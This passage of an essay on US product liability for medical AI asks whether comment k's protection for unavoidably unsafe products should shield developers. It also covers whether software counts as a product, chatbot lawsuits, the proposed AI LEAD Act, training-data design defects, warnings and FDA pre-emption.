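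The law professor Ryan Abbott argues more broadly for applying negligence rather than strict liability when a computer takes over a person's role and makes the activity safer. He argues that strict liability is easier to prove and would discourage useful innovation. Sharkey replies that the main test for design defects already resembles negligence because it weighs risks against benefits. If she is right, developers would gain less from escaping strict liability than Thomas and Abbott suggest.

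Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) against choosing one rule for all AI. They would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting and the type of harm. This approach could include a special rule for medical software but doesn't require one.

### The case for keeping developers liable

Sharkey also starts from drugs, but she draws a different lesson. Companies must test a drug in three phases of clinical trials before the FDA will approve it, yet much remains unknown until doctors prescribe it to a larger and more varied population. A company that learns of a new risk should take the evidence to the FDA. If it doesn't, an injured patient can sue, and the evidence may come out in the lawsuit. Sharkey thinks medical AI needs the same arrangement, particularly while regulators are still working out how to supervise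 software that changes after release.

In the melanoma example, somebody has to discover that a better training set would have caught 20 of the missed cancers. The developer may have little reason to look if it won't be liable for the harm. A patient's lawyer has a strong reason to look, and can use the court's powers to obtain the company's test results. Other hospitals and the FDA might then learn about the problem.

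This is a good argument against immunity and against a fund that replaced lawsuits, but it is less clearly an argument against comment k. Drug makers in many states already have comment k's protection, and the lawsuits that Sharkey values have continued because patients can still sue over missing warnings. Some information might be lost if courts dismissed design claims before patients could see the company's documents, as they usually did in the device cases that Horvath studied. But a patient with a plausible negligence or warning claim could still see those documents.

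Others would make it easier to sue. Chan (2022), in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, proposes treating doctors, hospitals and developers as a single enterprise that is strictly liable for the harm its AI causes. Sundholm, in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, supports a similar rule for systems that keep learning and whose calculations people cannot fully understand. Sundholm would make liability joint and several, so the patient could recover the full amount from any one defendant, and the defendants would divide the cost among themselves.

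Both are responding to the difficulty of determining who was responsible. A missed melanoma might be due to the training data, a poor photograph or a doctor who ignored a warning on the screen. With separate claims, each defendant can blame the others, and the patient may recover nothing. Chan argues that shared liability would help patients and give everyone involved a strong incentive to take care. It might also encourage hospitals to demand better evidence before buying a system, though a small clinic would have little influence over how a large company trained its software.

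Abraham and Sharkey are less worried about how hard it is to see inside an AI system. They argue that courts can often apply existing standards by looking at the outcome and asking whether the conduct or the design was reasonable. A patient with a missed melanoma would not have to explain how the software reached its answer. She could run the same photograph through a version trained on better data and see whether that version found the cancer. But she would need the photograph, the original software and the better version, and the developer may be the only one that has all three.

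## Does medical AI meet the conditions, and how much would the protection change?

Thomas assumed that the errors of medical AI are unavoidable. Comment k also requires a product, proper preparation and a proper warning, and each of these conditions is harder to apply to software than to a drug.

### Is it a product?

A court might treat software as a service, like a doctor's advice, rather than as a product, like a pill. Courts have often hesitated to apply products liability to software, partly because it is intangible. If the software counts as a service, an injured patient would have to prove negligence, and comment k would give the developer no extra protection because it is an exception to strict liability.

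Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, argue that courts are more likely to treat software as a product if the FDA regulates it. The FDA regulates products such as drugs and devices, while the states license doctors and others who provide services. When the agency classifies software as a medical device, it therefore also classifies it as a product. A state court that disagreed would in effect be ruling that the FDA had exceeded its powers, which is a question for the federal courts. Judges also tend to defer to the agency on technical classifications.

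This argument doesn't cover all medical AI. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the FDA can regulate software that analyses medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It can regulate other software that makes recommendations to health professionals only if the developer doesn't intend them to check the basis for the recommendations themselves. Evans and Pasquale point out that developers therefore have a strong incentive to say that their software is explainable, whether or not it is. They might avoid FDA regulation this way and then argue that they provide a service.

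The recent cases are about chatbots, and they give only modest support to treating AI software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with a chatbot. The company asked a federal trial court in Florida to dismiss her design claim because software is not a tangible good. The court let the claim go forward in May 2025, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) says the court found that the app was a product so long as the defect arose from its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

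In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court judge addressed the coordination of a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, but the case name reflects the plaintiffs' allegations, not a court decision. In October 2026, OpenAI was still arguing in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

In one of the newer suits, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the arteries of the lungs), as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) adds that he accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. That accusation would fit awkwardly with a products claim, because practising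 medicine is a service.

### What would the AI LEAD Act do?

Congress could settle whether medical AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, which is the first effect listed in Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Its definition of those systems includes software that makes or facilitates predictions, recommendations or decisions, which is broad enough to cover medical AI.

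The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) would let patients sue developers in federal court. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system even if the developer had taken "all possible care", though the patient would normally have to prove a reasonable alternative design. Complying with safety regulations would count in the developer's favour but would not rule out a defect.

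The proposed AI LEAD Act has no exception for unavoidably unsafe products. If it passed, a patient in a state that protected medical AI under comment k could probably bring a claim under the federal law instead. But at the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's bill tracker still listed it only as introduced (*AI LEAD Act*). Representative Lori Trahan has since drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

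### Is the danger unavoidable?

All diagnostic software will make some errors, but some of those errors are avoidable. Some melanomas look just like harmless moles in a photograph, and no available training data would help software tell them apart. But if a system misses melanomas on dark skin because its developer trained it mostly on pictures of light skin, better data would prevent many of those misses.

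Evans and Pasquale treat the choice of training data as a central design decision. If the data set is too small, inaccurate or unrepresentative of the patients, the software cannot give those patients accurate recommendations, even if the code runs as intended. They observe that an alternative design "seemingly always exists", namely the same software with better data.

This approach also avoids the problem that courts have long been reluctant to treat information itself as a defective product. They have rejected a claim over dangerous misinformation in a book, for example. Here the patient's claim would be about the software, and the data would only be a feature of its design.

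This argument works only if the better data set was a reasonable alternative. A developer can nearly always imagine a better data set, so without that limit almost every error would look avoidable. Evans and Pasquale would leave it to the judge or jury to consider the cost of the additional data, the delay, and whether the developer could have obtained the data at all. Hospitals might refuse to share their images, or a disease might be so rare that few images exist. Waiting two years for more data might also harm the patients whom the existing version would have helped.

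Prosser wrote instead about what people know how to make safe, regardless of cost. If better data were available only at a ruinous price, a literal reading of comment k would not protect the developer, because somebody knew how to avoid the danger. But the developer would probably still win the design claim, since the patient could not show a reasonable alternative. If the better data were affordable, the danger would be avoidable on any reading, and the developer should not get the protection.

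In a state that decides case by case whether comment k applies, the rule would mostly help developers who already had a good defence. It would matter more in a state that protected medical AI as a category. A court there might never ask whether the danger was avoidable, and a developer with poor training data would get the same protection as one with the best data available.

Comment k better fits software that keeps learning after release. Tschider (2021), in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the algorithm doctors end up using may be completely different from the one in the clinical trials. The developer can prevent this by "locking" the software so that it stops learning, but Tschider thinks locking greatly reduces how effective it can be. Locked software is then closer to Henderson and Twerski's car without an engine, because removing the danger also removes much of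 the benefit. However, when Evans and Pasquale wrote, the FDA had authorised only locked software.

### Is it properly prepared?

A drug maker fails this condition if it sells a contaminated batch, which is a manufacturing defect that comment k does not normally excuse. Such defects may be rare in software because copies of a program are normally identical, but there are two arguments for treating some AI failures as manufacturing defects.

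The first comes from Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University and the Reporter for the ALI's project on civil liability for AI. The 1998 Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, and treats malfunctions in the same way. Manufacturers design airbags to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If an airbag meets that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned.

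Geistfeld argues that AI safety measures are different because developers typically code them as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The developer intends the safe outcome itself, so every harm that the measure should have prevented departs from the intended design, even if the developer was careful and could not have avoided the failure. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" on measures that reduce harm.

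He thinks the original understanding of section 402A offers a solution. On his account, liability under the section was really based on a product malfunctioning in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations. Consumers adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to be free of risk, so an injury caused by AI would not automatically be a malfunction.

This argument suggests that comment k would do little for developers, though Geistfeld does not say so himself. If every failure to meet a safety goal is a manufacturing defect, then software that fails to meet one was not properly prepared, and comment k would not protect the developer when a patient was hurt. If courts instead accept his reading of section 402A, an adequate warning would defeat many claims by itself, and developers would have less need of comment k.

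How far this applies to medical AI depends on what the developer intended. If it programmed a system never to recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, any such recommendation would depart from the design. But one missed melanoma would be consistent with the design of a system meant to detect 90% of them.

Evans and Pasquale make the other argument, which is about software that developers describe as explainable. A developer that avoided FDA regulation by saying that doctors could check its software's reasoning has stated its intended design. A patient could ask her doctor to explain to the jury how the software reached its recommendation. If the doctor could not, the software would have departed from that design, and the patient would have proved a manufacturing defect.

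This would be an effective answer to developers who exaggerate, but it may not be as easy as suggested. Every copy would have the same flaw, so a court might call it a design defect, which comment k does cover. The patient would also have to prove that the flaw caused the injury, perhaps by showing that a doctor who understood the reasoning would have rejected the advice.

### Is the warning proper?

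An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some patients, and it may barely change when their results get worse. Suppose that software misses 30% of tumours in a group that accounts for one tumour in twenty, and 9% of tumours in everyone else. The average is about 10%. If the software began to miss half of that group's tumours, the average would rise only to about 11%.

Evans and Pasquale report that developers strongly oppose sharing their training data and at most offer summary statistics, such as the number of patients and their demographics. A doctor could learn from these that the data included few patients from a particular group, but not how often the software fails for that group. A proper warning would need to give separate error rates for groups at materially higher risk, at least where the developer knew or could have known of the difference.

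Updates can also make a warning out of date, since average performance might improve while results for one group get worse. To be sure of comment k's protection, the developer would probably have to repeat its tests and revise the warning with each significant update.

Who receives the warning also matters. The learned intermediary doctrine depends on the doctor being able to judge the risks. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this for generative AI, which can invent a fluent and convincing chain of evidence. A busy doctor may be less able than the developer to detect the error.

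In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Etkin and Joralemon distinguish AI that supports a doctor from AI that advises patients directly. A developer may still be able to rely on the learned intermediary doctrine if a doctor exercises independent judgement before any recommendation reaches the patient. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, there is no intermediary, so the developer has a duty to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or something else would then apply to the developer.

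A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes may not be enough to make patients check its advice. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information and nearly a third of those users had changed their medicines because of it. They also cite an experiment in which lay people could not reliably distinguish inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers and trusted both about equally.

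AI can also take over some prescribing. A pilot in Utah lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions, though Etkin and Joralemon set it aside because it raises separate licensing questions. A state could go further and let an AI issue new prescriptions with gradually less supervision. A doctor might have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

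A doctor could act on a warning about the software before the 50th patient got the medicine. The 300th patient might already have started treatment when a doctor looked at the case, and a doctor might never look at the 600th patient's case. The developer might therefore have to warn later patients directly, even if it never changed the software. It might also have trouble getting comment k's protection, because some courts protect only devices that patients must obtain through a doctor.

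### Which claims does federal law already block?

Even if medical AI meets all the conditions, comment k matters only when a patient could otherwise sue. Federal law already blocks some claims through pre-emption.

Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device, caused infections, infertility and deaths. The law divides devices into three classes by risk, with the most dangerous in Class III. It also pre-empts state safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Tschider explains that the effect on patients depends largely on how the FDA reviewed the device.

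New Class III devices generally need premarket approval. The maker must submit evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials, and a panel of experts reviews the application. The 510(k) process is shorter and requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let patients bring state-law claims over devices that had gone through the shorter process. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal law pre-empts most claims over devices with premarket approval. A jury that found such a device unreasonably dangerous would in effect add to the FDA's requirements. Patients can still bring a "parallel" claim under state law if the maker broke a federal requirement that matches a state duty. Tschider considers this exception very narrow, partly because the federal requirement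 must be mandatory and specific enough.

Most claims over medical AI should survive if the FDA keeps it out of Class III. Evans and Pasquale expect the agency's approach to software to leave state product liability claims open, except possibly for Class III devices. Tschider notes that the FDA usually puts software in a lower class when a doctor makes the diagnosis with its help. QuantX, for example, looks for breast cancer in scans but requires a radiologist to confirm the result.

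The law is less certain for devices that combine parts with different FDA status. A surgical robot might have premarket approval while the AI that directs it has only 510(k) clearance. Tschider fears that courts could treat the AI as part of the approved robot, leaving an injured patient with neither a thorough FDA review of the software nor a right to sue. In *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), a federal appeals court assessed one component of an artificial hip separately and held that claims about it were pre-empted because it had premarket approval, although the hip system had only 510(k) clearance. The same reasoning should allow claims over AI that has only 510(k) clearance, but the courts have not settled this.

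### What would comment k still change?

The table compares a patient's position with and without comment k. The last five rows assume that the software is a product and that federal law does not pre-empt the claim.

| Claim | Without comment k | With comment k |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim, if the software is a service | The patient must prove negligence | No change |
| Any claim, if the software has premarket approval | Mostly pre-empted | Hardly any change |
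| Manufacturing defect | Strict liability | No change in most courts |
| Failure to warn | Usually depends on what the developer could have known | Little change |
| Negligence | The patient must prove carelessness | No change in most courts |
| Design defect under a risk-utility test | The patient must usually prove a reasonable alternative design | The patient must also prove carelessness |
| Design defect under a consumer-expectations test | The patient must prove that the software was less safe than ordinary consumers expect | The patient must prove carelessness instead |

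For design claims, Evans and Pasquale think courts would probably apply a risk-utility test, because jurors could not judge the risks of such complex software without expert help. Like Sharkey, they think this test resembles negligence, and they cite its requirement of a reasonable alternative. A developer that ignored an affordable and clearly better data set would probably lose under either rule.

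A design claim and a negligence claim would have different results if a better design was practicable but the developer was not careless in missing it. Suppose a hospital supplied images with the wrong diagnoses attached, and no reasonable check would have revealed the mistake. Software trained on the correct diagnoses would have been safer and no more expensive. A patient who showed this might win a design claim but would lose a negligence claim. Even this gap would narrow in a court that held developers responsible only for foreseeable risks.

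Strict liability can also apply to other companies that sold the software, even if they were not careless. This could matter if the developer were bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction. Evans and Pasquale add that developers often use contracts to shift liability to hospitals, and that some contracts for health records software stop hospitals from disclosing safety problems. Such terms cannot take away a patient's right to sue, but they can make it harder to find out what the developer did wrong.

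Comment k could most disadvantage patients who are underrepresented in the training data. Evans and Pasquale worry that software could outperform doctors for most patients even though its developer ignored bias in the data. A patient harmed by that bias might lose a negligence claim if the court compared the software with an unaided doctor. In a design claim, she could compare it with software trained on more representative data, but comment k would take that claim away. Losing it would matter much less if courts also compared AI with other AI in negligence claims, as Griffin expects.
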